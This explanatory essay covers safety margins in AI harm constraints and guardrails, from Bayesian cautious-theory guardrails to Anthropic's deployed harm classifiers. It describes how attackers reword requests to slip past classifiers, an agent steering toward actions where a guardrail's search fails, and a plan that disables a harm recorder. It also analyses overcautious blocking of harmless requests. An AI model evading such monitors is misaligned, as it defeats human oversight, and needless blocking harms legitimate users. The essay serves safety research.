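The researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, resampling 1,000 training prompts each time, with a limit of 0 and a δ of 10%. None of the resulting models exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. Treating the runs as independent gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%, just under the 10% allowed by δ. But every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment shows that the inflated limit in training worked and provides no evidence on how well the test catches unsafe candidates.

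In a second experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers trained one model per method for each of five limits:

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | exceeded | exceeded |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

Each entry comes from a single run, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this is too few to establish a failure rate. They also didn't test Safe RLHF with a slightly lower limit, which would have been a useful comparison because a fixed margin might have prevented the two failures.

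For an outside opinion, the researchers had a GPT-4 model (GPT-4o mini) compare the two methods' answers. The counts below are for the Llama model:

| Comparison | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 safety prompts, overall | 23 | 46 | 14 |
| 100 test prompts, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 100 test prompts, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |

Only the lead in helpfulness is clearly larger than chance would produce. The lead in harmlessness is borderline, and the one on the safety prompts could easily be luck. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave similar results. It is odd that a stricter limit on harm would make answers more helpful, so part of that gain may come from HC-RLHF's different reinforcement learning algorithm.

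### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the average cost, not the share of harmful answers. In the normal example, a model with an average of −1 would easily pass the final test even though 31% of its answers are harmful. The actual models did much better, with 97–99% of their answers below 0 according to the cost model, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this. To bound the share of harmful answers, a developer could score each answer 1 if its cost is above 0 and 0 otherwise, then apply a confidence bound to the average score.

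A more serious gap is that the guarantee covers only the scores of a learned cost model, which can be wrong. If the cost model scores recipes written as fiction five points too low, it does so both in training and in the test, so adding test prompts only narrows the interval around the wrong average. The optimizer's curse makes this worse. To bound the cost model's errors, developers need either human judgments of the final model's answers or assumptions about which theories of harm are plausible, as in Bayesian harm bounds. If people read 299 randomly chosen answers and judge none of them harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that people would judge fewer than 1% of the model's answers harmful, regardless of the cost model's scores.

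HC-RLHF fits its cost model to comparisons alone and drops the terms for safe and unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. A limit of 0 then has no fixed meaning. Adding the same constant to every score would leave the comparisons unchanged but might turn a pass into a failure.

Like conformal risk control, HC-RLHF assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection and leave the problem to future work.

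The method builds caution into its training limit and confidence bound, but its final test relies on unbiased estimates of the average score. If the estimates were 0.1 too low, the error would exceed the whole margin of 0.04. Deliberately inflated estimates would not make the method return unsafe models more often, but they would make it reject some acceptable ones, and the stated 10% risk of failure would no longer be accurate. Here the developer needs accurate estimates to choose a small margin and know what it achieves.

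### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, compares whole cost distributions instead of averages. Under first-order stochastic dominance, one model's costs are lower than another's if, for every cost level, the first model exceeds that level no more often than the second. Equivalently, each quantile of its costs is at most as high. The first model's average cost and CVaR are then no higher than the second's, and it gives harmful answers no more often.

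Their method, RAD, compares the trained model with the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It sorts the costs of each, measures how much lower the new model's cost is at each quantile, and requires the improvements to add up to at least κ:

average over all quantiles of max(old cost − new cost, 0) ≥ κ.

This is weaker than dominance, because quantiles that get worse count as zero in the average. Suppose κ is 10, and training reduces the lowest nine tenths of costs by 12 but raises the highest tenth by 20. The improvements average 10.8 over all quantiles, so the model meets the constraint even though its worst answers have become much worse. Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee holds only if such reversals disappear, and report that they typically do by the end of training.

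Designers can also give some quantiles more weight. Equal weights target the average, weight on only the worst 10% targets CVaR, and weight on a single quantile targets the quantity that a chance constraint limits. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times with each of seven weightings and compared it with Safe RLHF. GPT-4o mini also judged which model's answers were less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that none of the models had trained on. The table shows four of the weightings:

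| Method | Safe according to the cost model | HarmBench, against Safe RLHF: better / tie / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, around the 90% quantile | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| RAD, worst 10% | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |

Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD consistently produced more safe answers, but two of the seven weightings did slightly worse than Safe RLHF on average. The version targeting a single quantile was the least safe and the least stable, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs, perhaps because training on one quantile neglects the others. The advantages on HarmBench were modest, and the results varied by several points from run to run.

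Targeting the worst 10% worked best as measured by the cost model. Compared with Safe RLHF, that version had lower costs in the worst tenth but a higher average cost, and the reward model rated its answers as less helpful. A designer who cares mostly about rare, severe harms might accept that tradeoff, provided the cost model is accurate for severe cases. Cost models often have few examples of such cases, so weighting the worst cases more heavily makes the result depend more on the scores with the least evidence behind them.

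The group next returned to limiting average cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged, have it write several answers, and pick the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. Average cost under the ideal version of this rule never rises as λ increases, so a simple search on a small set of prompts finds the λ that meets the limit. An operator can then change the level of caution without retraining. But picking the best-scoring of several answers brings back the optimizer's curse, and the researchers warn that λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the ones used to set it.

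## Judging an action by the most cautious plausible theory

A confidence bound on a cost model's scores doesn't help if the cost model is wrong about what causes harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses many theories of how the world works instead of a single model. It drops the theories that the data make implausible and rejects an action if any remaining theory gives it too high a probability of harm.

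They compare this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. The committee's highest prediction of harm can't understate the risk, because it is at least as high as the correct member's prediction. In practice some theories are more credible than others, so the guardrail weights them by their posterior probability, which is proportional to a theory's prior probability times the probability of the observed data under that theory.

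### Three theories about a new kind of request

Suppose a chatbot starts to receive a new kind of chemistry request, and the operator considers three theories. Under theory A (prior probability 60%), 1% of these requests are harmful. Under theory B (30%), 10% are harmful. Under theory C (10%), the requests are part of an attack and 40% are harmful. Reviewers then read randomly chosen conversations and find no harm in any.

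After five conversations, the probability of this result is 0.99⁵ = 0.951 under A, 0.9⁵ = 0.590 under B and 0.6⁵ = 0.078 under C. Multiplying by the priors and rescaling gives posteriors of 75.5%, 23.4% and 1.0%. The averaged probability of harm is 0.755 × 1% + 0.234 × 10% + 0.010 × 40% = 3.5%.

The cautious estimate depends on a plausibility cutoff, α. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones. With α = 0.01, theory C just qualifies, and the cautious estimate is 40%. With α = 0.05, only A and B remain, and the estimate is 10%. With α = 0.3, only A remains, and the estimate is 1%, which is lower than the average.

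| Harmless conversations read | Posterior of A, B, C | Average | Most cautious theory, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 5 | 75.5%, 23.4%, 1.0% | 3.5% | 40% |
| 20 | 93.1%, 6.9%, under 0.001% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.6%, 0.4%, almost 0 | 1.0% | 1% |

If the operator blocks requests with more than a 5% chance of harm, the average allows these requests after three harmless conversations and the cautious rule after 41. A 5% threshold means that a missed harm counts as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, if the priors are right, the false alarms from blocking between those two points outweigh the harms prevented. The cautious rule makes sense for an operator who doubts the priors, or who thinks that repeating a mistake thousands of times is more than thousands of times as bad as making it once.

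### What the bounds guarantee

Bengio and colleagues prove two bounds, one for observations drawn independently from the same distribution and one for data of any kind.

For independent data, the cautious theory is the one with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. Its posterior is p and its harm probability is h, and those of the true theory are p\* and h\*. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so p\* × h ≥ p × h. The cautious theory has the highest product, so p × h ≥ p\* × h\*. Together these give h ≥ h\*, so the harm probability under the cautious theory is at least as high as the true one.

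This rule's weakness is that nobody knows how much data is enough. In the example, it picks theory B after five conversations but theory A after 20, which gives an estimate of 1%. If B is true, there is a 12% chance that the first 20 conversations are all harmless, in which case the rule's estimate is a tenth of the true risk.

The general bound uses the cutoff α and a failure probability δ. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

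then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory that passes the cutoff.

The proof tracks 1 divided by the true theory's posterior, which on average never rises as data arrive. A positive number that behaves this way has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing twentyfold. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior stays above δ times its prior, and the theory never drops out.

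In the example, α = 0.01 and theory C has a prior of 10%, so if C is true, the guardrail has at most about a 10% chance of ever dropping it. Six harmless conversations in a row are enough for the guardrail to drop C, and the probability of that happening if C is true is 4.7%.

The prior matters because a theory that starts with little weight needs a very low cutoff α to pass. A low cutoff can also admit many other theories, and one alarming theory among them is enough to block an action. The nth most probable theory has at most 1/n of the combined posterior of the first n, so at most 1/α theories can pass, which is 100 for α = 0.01 and a million for α = 0.000001.

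### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit, a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown rewards. Each of the ten arms has a random selection of ten possible features. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and each reward also includes random noise with a variance of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely and updates its beliefs after every reward.

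If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so choosing the best arm causes an explosion about half the time. Bengio and colleagues designed the bandit this way to imitate cases where what a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

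They ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several limits on the probability of an explosion. The first guardrail used the cautious theory from the independent-data bound, although the data here are not independent. The second used the general bound with various values of α. The third used the plain Bayesian average, and the fourth used the true probability, which would not be available in practice.

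With a low α, the general guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. The independent-data guardrail was similarly strict. With α close to 1, the general guardrail rarely rejected anything, and many episodes ended in an explosion. Intermediate values of α did about as well as the Bayesian average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse.

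Using the average led to no explosions when the limit was low, but many when it was high. Even with the cheating guardrail, many episodes ended in an explosion when it allowed a risk of up to 10% per action, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. A limit on the risk of each action is therefore much weaker than the same limit on the risk of the whole episode.

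Each hidden list has a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005. An α that low was so restrictive because every list passed the cutoff at the start, including the one in which all ten features contribute to the reward. Under that list, any arm with many features is likely to explode. If the guardrail rejects all the arms for this reason, the agent never gets the rewards that would show which features contribute.

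A high α fails for the opposite reason. With α = 0.1, at most ten of the 1,024 lists can pass. In a separate test without rejections, Bengio and colleagues found that high values of α usually understated the risk of arms with a true 50% chance of exploding. The rule still often overstated risk, but mostly for less dangerous arms. Noisy ratings led to the same pattern of errors.

These results don't favor deliberate bias, since an operator who wanted fewer explosions could get them by keeping the average and lowering the limit. But the test suited the average unusually well, because the experimenters drew the hidden lists from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. The cautious rule is most useful when the prior is wrong, which the experiment didn't test.

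### A later design that returns to the average

Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and Damiano Fornasiere, who worked on the 2024 paper, also contributed to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026). The later paper describes a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts without pursuing goals. Its guardrail estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. For example, an increase in probability from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70.

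The harm estimate here approximates the posterior average. The designers put the caution in the threshold, setting it low enough to allow for errors in the approximation. If the estimate may be off by one percentage point, an operator who wants the average to stay below 5% has to block at 4%.

The authors warn that many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects add, a 1% chance of harm becomes 60%. They also note that the design treats withholding an answer as the safe choice, so cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

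Their main theorem concerns predictors that would be dangerous even behind the guardrail. They argue that training rarely produces one, because such a predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way on many questions, and training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. In their example, a chatbot seriously harms 100 users only if the guardrail errs on 100 conversation turns for each. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and a single blind spot could cause all of the errors, as happened on a smaller scale with ensembles of reward models. The theorem's two main quantities can't be computed in practice, and it doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data.

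A prediction can also change what it predicts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a startup whose investors read a forecast of its success. A forecast of either 10% or 90% would prove correct once announced. Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, the smallest one that stays correct however readers narrow it down. A guardrail could compare the highest probability in the set with its limit. But the smallest set may omit some self-fulfilling probabilities, so an operator would need Heitzig's larger version, which includes them all.

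### Concepts that include as little as possible

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a similar kind of caution for learned concepts. *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives an example in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. The rule "all odd numbers" fits, but so do the much narrower rules "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "prime numbers from 3 to 19". A conservative learner looks for a simple rule that includes as few cases as possible.

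An AI that has to make a burrito might first be shown five burritos and five other things. If none of the other things is a poisoned burrito, nothing in the examples would make the simplest rule exclude poison. Adding a burrito with one poison to the other things might not exclude burritos with a different poison. A narrow rule could exclude every poison, because none of the five burritos contained any. For the same reason, a conservative planner would buy ingredients at a store instead of building a burrito with nanomachines, or would ask a person to check the unusual step.

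A reader of the page suggested that this amounts to a classifier with a large penalty for wrongly accepting a case (a false negative, if the classifier is detecting harm). But a conservative learner also needs a preference for narrow rules, because the penalty doesn't affect the choice between rules that already fit every example, as all three number rules do. Weighted training of large networks has the same limitation.

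Under the committee approach, the guardrail accepts only numbers that every plausible rule accepts. It therefore accepts 7 but rejects 9, which isn't prime, and 21, which is too large. But the rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" also fits the data, and if it counts as plausible, the guardrail rejects 7 too. Yudkowsky excludes this rule because it isn't simple. Bengio and colleagues have to exclude it with a low prior and the cutoff α.

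A commenter on Arbital also questions whether conservatism needs separate work. If people have a process that can reliably identify burritos, the commenter argues, an AI that has learned what is "definitely a burrito" can earn a high reward by making those. If they have no such process and only hope that the AI generalizes as intended, the commenter considers the situation hopeless. Yudkowsky warns on his page that a powerful optimizer might find a dangerous case inside even a narrow concept.

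### An agent that avoids anything unprecedented

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that judges whole plans by their worst case. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest, much like pessimistic reward learning. It sometimes defers to a mentor, such as a person, mainly when the mentor might earn much more reward.

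The agent provably ends up earning at least as much as the mentor, and it asks for help less and less often. It can also earn more than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, imagine a model that matches the true world until E occurs and then gives no reward ever again. The data can't count against this model while E hasn't happened. If β is high enough to keep it, a plan that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

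(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the true model's prior probability and c is the alternative model's prior divided by w. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. But if w is 1% and c is 0.1%, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 99.99995%.

The result applies to good events too, so the agent would avoid being the first to give patients a new vaccine just as it would avoid causing a new disaster. It can still act because complicated events usually have a small c, so a given β rules out only events with simple enough descriptions. Raising β to cover obscure dangers therefore also blocks more new events that are harmless.

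Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent requires far too much computation to run except with very simple models. They also cite a 2003 study by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Allowing only what lies among safe examples

A more practical related method learns limits from demonstrations. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) assume that several safe drivers obey the same unknown limits while pursuing different goals. They describe each driver's behavior by average totals of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars, and assume that each limit caps a weighted sum of these features.

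If one driver has a harm score of 3 and another a score of 5, and both are within an unknown limit, then someone who drives like each of them half the time has a score of 4 and is also within it. The method applies the committee rule without a plausibility cutoff, allowing every mixture of the demonstrated behaviors and nothing else. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest set that can be guaranteed safe, because for any behavior outside it, some set of limits fits all the demonstrations and forbids that behavior.

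In simulated grids, the method consistently produced safe behavior, and its reward approached the highest that could be earned safely as it received more demonstrations. Methods that used the demonstrations to infer a reward instead of limits often produced behavior that broke the rules. In a driving simulator, the learned limits kept a car safe when it had to go straight, even though the demonstrations included only left and right turns, and when the other drivers became aggressive.

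The car needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. When the program couldn't find a plan inside the safe set, the car stood still before the intersection, which counted as safe but earned no reward. The safe set also excludes a driver who speeds less than every demonstrator, even if speeding less is safer. The guarantee fails if a demonstration was unsafe or the features leave out something that matters.

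### When the true theory is missing

All the Bayesian guarantees require the true theory to have some prior weight. Suppose the guardrail uses only two theories, with harm probabilities of 10% and 90%, and the truth is 50%. Each harmless case multiplies the odds in favor of the first theory by nine, and each harmful case divides them by nine. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues shows that the posterior never settles for theories of this kind. If the theories start with equal weight and α is 0.01, the guardrail drops the 90% theory whenever harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by three or more. Its "cautious" estimate is then 10%, below the true 50%, and more data won't fix this.

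Bengio and colleagues (2026) reply that theories written in ordinary language, mathematics and code can express any known scientific model, and they give longer theories exponentially less prior weight. This makes the premise more plausible, but it also makes the guarantee harder to use. If each extra bit of length halves the prior, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior of about 10^−30. A 95% guarantee then needs an α below 10^−31, and up to 10^31 theories could pass the cutoff.

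Some of those theories will predict harm from almost anything. The first of six open problems listed in the 2024 paper is how to limit this overcaution, and Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior. Some overcaution may be unavoidable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* proves that no guardrail program can block every dangerous program and only dangerous ones, if "dangerous" is a nontrivial property of what programs do. (*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) doesn't show how many harmless programs a guardrail has to block, so the proof doesn't favor one way of being cautious over another.)

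Keeping several theories helps when the data can't distinguish them. Suppose that under one theory an outcome counts as harmful if harm occurs, and under another if the system records harm. The two make the same predictions until the recording fails. Now consider a plan that would disable the recorder and then cause harm. If the second theory has 99% of the weight, averaging the two puts the plan's probability of harm at only about 1%. A guardrail that keeps both theories and judges the plan by the more cautious one rejects it.

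The other open problems are practical. Developers need ways to estimate the posteriors, search for the most cautious plausible theory while the system runs, work with partial theories, turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something with a probability, and correct for errors in these estimates. The search is a particular concern because missing the most cautious plausible theory leads the guardrail to underestimate the risk of harm. An agent that looks for actions the guardrail will accept may then settle on the ones where the search failed.

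## Safety margins in deployed harm classifiers

Companies that run harm classifiers on live traffic have to decide how much caution to add even though these problems are unsolved. The clearest public example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026 with classifiers deliberately set to block many harmless requests. Anthropic has since revised them several times and published its reasons.

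### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

The classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reports that they fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, and the rate varies widely between users. A programmer building a shopping site might never see a block, but a biologist would see them constantly, because Anthropic chose to block almost all biology queries.

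Anthropic's main reason was the size of the possible harm. Earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to bioweapons, and the company was no longer sure that this was enough. The underlying model had outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell, a skill that is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model fell short of the company's threshold for helping to develop novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

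Classifiers can also infer little about intent from the text of a biology request. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. An expert who wants to cause harm can describe the work as ordinary research, so any classifier will fail to distinguish some harmful requests from harmless ones.

The third reason was that waiting for more precise classifiers would, by Anthropic's estimate, have delayed the release by weeks or months. Opus, a weaker model, answers blocked requests, and it is all people would have had during the delay, so a blocked biologist lost little compared with no release. This is a good argument for launch day, but it gets weaker afterward, when the alternative to a broad classifier is a better one. Accepting these false positives also let Anthropic release the model sooner,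 whereas a company that cared only about avoiding misuse could have held it back.

### The margin diagram

Anthropic explains its safety margin with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly benign on the left to clearly harmful on the right. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary, including harmful requests and dual-use requests, which could serve either purpose. It also blocks a strip of probably benign requests next to the boundary, and this strip is the safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the margin for cybersecurity as much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

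The position of the boundary implies a judgment about how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm. Suppose the outermost part of the margin contains 100,000 requests, each with a 0.2% chance of being harmful. Blocking them stops about 200 harmful requests and 99,800 harmless ones, which makes sense only if a missed harm is at least 499 times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic describes the margin in words and pictures but gives no probability at its edge, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio it has chosen.

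The margin is also meant to absorb attempts to get around the classifier. Suppose a harmful request would normally score 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and an attacker finds a wording that divides the odds by 100. The score falls to 16%, although the request is as dangerous as before. It would now get past a threshold of 50% but not one of 10%. In Anthropic's view, many bypasses obtain only material within the margin and expose nothing dangerous. An operator who expects attackers to lower scores therefore has a reason to set a stricter threshold than the consequences of errors would justify if the scores were accurate.

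Anthropic seems to have added caution at different points for the two subjects. For cybersecurity, it sorts uses into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block all uses in the first two categories. They also blocked a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and some benign ones, such as debugging. Anthropic describes these blocks as part of a margin it can adjust. It categorizes requests by what they are and adds caution when it sets the boundary for blocking, much as those who favor accurate estimates recommend.

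The biology rules themselves were probably very broad at launch. Narrowing them took several weeks of rewriting and retraining, far longer than moving a threshold would have. Anthropic could not have used a score trained on rules that forbid almost all biology to tell which blocked requests were dangerous.

Anthropic widened the margin again in late June. Outside researchers had reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything the report demonstrated, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and flags more harmless coding requests. By Anthropic's account, the bypass gave little help to attackers, but it was very expensive for the company. A developer's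 own losses, like a drug regulator's fear of blame, can lead it to set a wider margin than the danger to the public justifies.

### What the 85% reduction measures

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had narrowed the biology classifier and that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. People asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork would now usually get an answer from Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model.

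Anthropic gave no miss rate alongside the 85%. It wrote only that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Without a miss rate, the reduction is compatible with very different classifiers. Suppose that out of 10,000 biology requests, the rules are meant to block 1,000, and that the launch classifier blocked all 10,000:

| Requests blocked | At launch | Revised, no misses | Revised, 20% missed |
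|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,000 | 500 | 700 |
| Meant to be blocked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Both revised classifiers cut fallbacks by 85%, but one of them lets through 200 requests that it should have blocked.

Anthropic's later description, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, also differs from its first because it applies the 85% to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, not to all biology fallbacks. The two figures would be nearly the same if such questions made up almost all of the fallbacks at launch, which is plausible because Anthropic was blocking nearly everything and most people who ask about biology are not researchers. Neither figure is the false positive rate, which would be the share of harmless requests that the classifier still blocks.

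It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier. Anthropic rewrote the rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, which would reduce blocking even if the classifier were no better at recognizing danger. The company also credits the classifier with getting better at telling harmless queries from dual-use ones. It could have separated the two effects by scoring the old and new classifiers against the same labels and comparing their false positives at an equal miss rate.

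### Changes since August

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with the same biology safeguards and revised cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the company chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cybersecurity, but that the classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session.

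Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have and attackers often don't. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs. But its classifiers also blocked significantly less of the purely defensive coding work than Fable 5's did, though more than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

Anthropic published some evidence on how often Fable 5.1's classifiers miss harmful requests. The classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful cybersecurity examples, so the test can no longer show improvement. With no misses, the number of examples limits how low a miss rate the test can establish. In another test, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries and got useful information for two of them, both dual-use. If the harmful queries were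 a random sample of what such an attacker might ask, zero successes in 100 would give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3%. That is encouraging, but a 3% miss rate would still be high for a catastrophic harm.

Anthropic has kept the basic arrangement since then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes the public model as having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and directs specialists to programs for verified users.

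### How a fallback changes the right threshold

When a classifier fires on Fable 5, an Opus model normally answers instead, and the user sees a notice. An honest user who is blocked by mistake then loses only the difference between the two models' answers. This makes false alarms less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold for blocking.

The weaker model may also help people who mean harm, and this works in the other direction. Suppose that under outright refusal, a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Let v be the share of the answer's benefit that the weaker model preserves, and h the share of the harm that it would still enable. The threshold is then

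(1 − v) / ((1 − v) + 99 × (1 − h)).

| Action when the classifier fires | Benefit preserved (v) | Harm still enabled (h) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Fallback, everyday health question | 90% | 0% | 0.1% |
| The same, with a riskier fallback model | 90% | 50% | 0.2% |
| The same, with an equally risky fallback model | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Fallback, specialized drug design | 20% | 0% | 0.8% |

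The fallback therefore justifies a lower threshold only if the weaker model preserves a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. For everyday questions, Opus probably preserves most of the benefit. It preserves much less for a professional who needs Fable's specialized abilities, and the last row shows that the threshold for such requests should hardly change. A broad classifier with a fallback is thus easy to defend for a patient asking about symptoms, but much harder for a drug designer.

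Some false alarms also do more harm than a single weaker answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a switched conversation stays with Opus unless the user changes it back, which may trigger another block while the original request remains in the conversation. Files and search results can also set off the classifiers, so the user may not know what triggered them. Developers using the model through its API get no fallback unless they set one up. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which a safeguard intervened, so a false alarm can be as damaging as a refusal for an agent partway through a long job.

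To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for requests blocked before any answer appears if the biology, copying or AI development classifiers flagged them. It says these categories had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Requests blocked at that stage are free in the other categories, including cybersecurity. This is a sensible way to limit what users pay for false alarms, though a biologist whose honest request is wrongly blocked still pays.

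### The hidden safeguard that Anthropic withdrew

At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards targeted people using the model to develop competing frontier language models. It made Fable's help less effective, for example by modifying the prompt, without notifying users or falling back to another model. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. After complaints, the company replaced the safeguard within 48 hours with a visible fallback to Opus, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff."

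According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, making the safeguard visible will increase false positives. Anthropic was more guarded in its statement to Fortune, warning only that users might see more false alarms while it adapted the classifiers to new threats. Still, a visible safeguard would plausibly block more, because a notice tells people testing the system when they have crossed the boundary, and they can adjust their requests until they get through. A wider margin makes this probing less useful.

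More false positives can also be acceptable when a safeguard is visible, because someone who gets a notice can rephrase the request, use another model or report the mistake, while someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may trust it and build on it. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly affects 300 requests in a million and a visible one wrongly affects 900. The visible one does less harm overall if each of its errors does less than a third as much harm as a hidden one. User reports also help the developer find errors, whereas a hidden safeguard produces few complaints to learn from.

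### How a better classifier shrinks the margin

Fable 5's classifiers extend the work described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which Anthropic researchers wrote rules for allowed and forbidden content, had language models generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of general chemistry questions and 26.05% of expert ones. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread and face the same threshold, the average expert question is about 1.5 standard deviations closer to that threshold. An average false positive rate across all users would therefore understate how often experts get blocked.

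The researchers also found that larger classifiers had fewer false positives at the same level of robustness. A simple model explains why. Suppose that harmless requests and harmful requests both have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and that the operator always sets the threshold to miss 1% of harmful ones. The false positive rate then depends only on how far apart the two averages are:

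| Distance between the averages | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 25% |
| 4 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.4% |

The operator is equally cautious about missed harm in every row. The margin shrinks because the classifier better separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so fewer harmless requests score above the threshold. Raising every score by the same amount would not change the distance between the two groups, so the tradeoff would stay the same.

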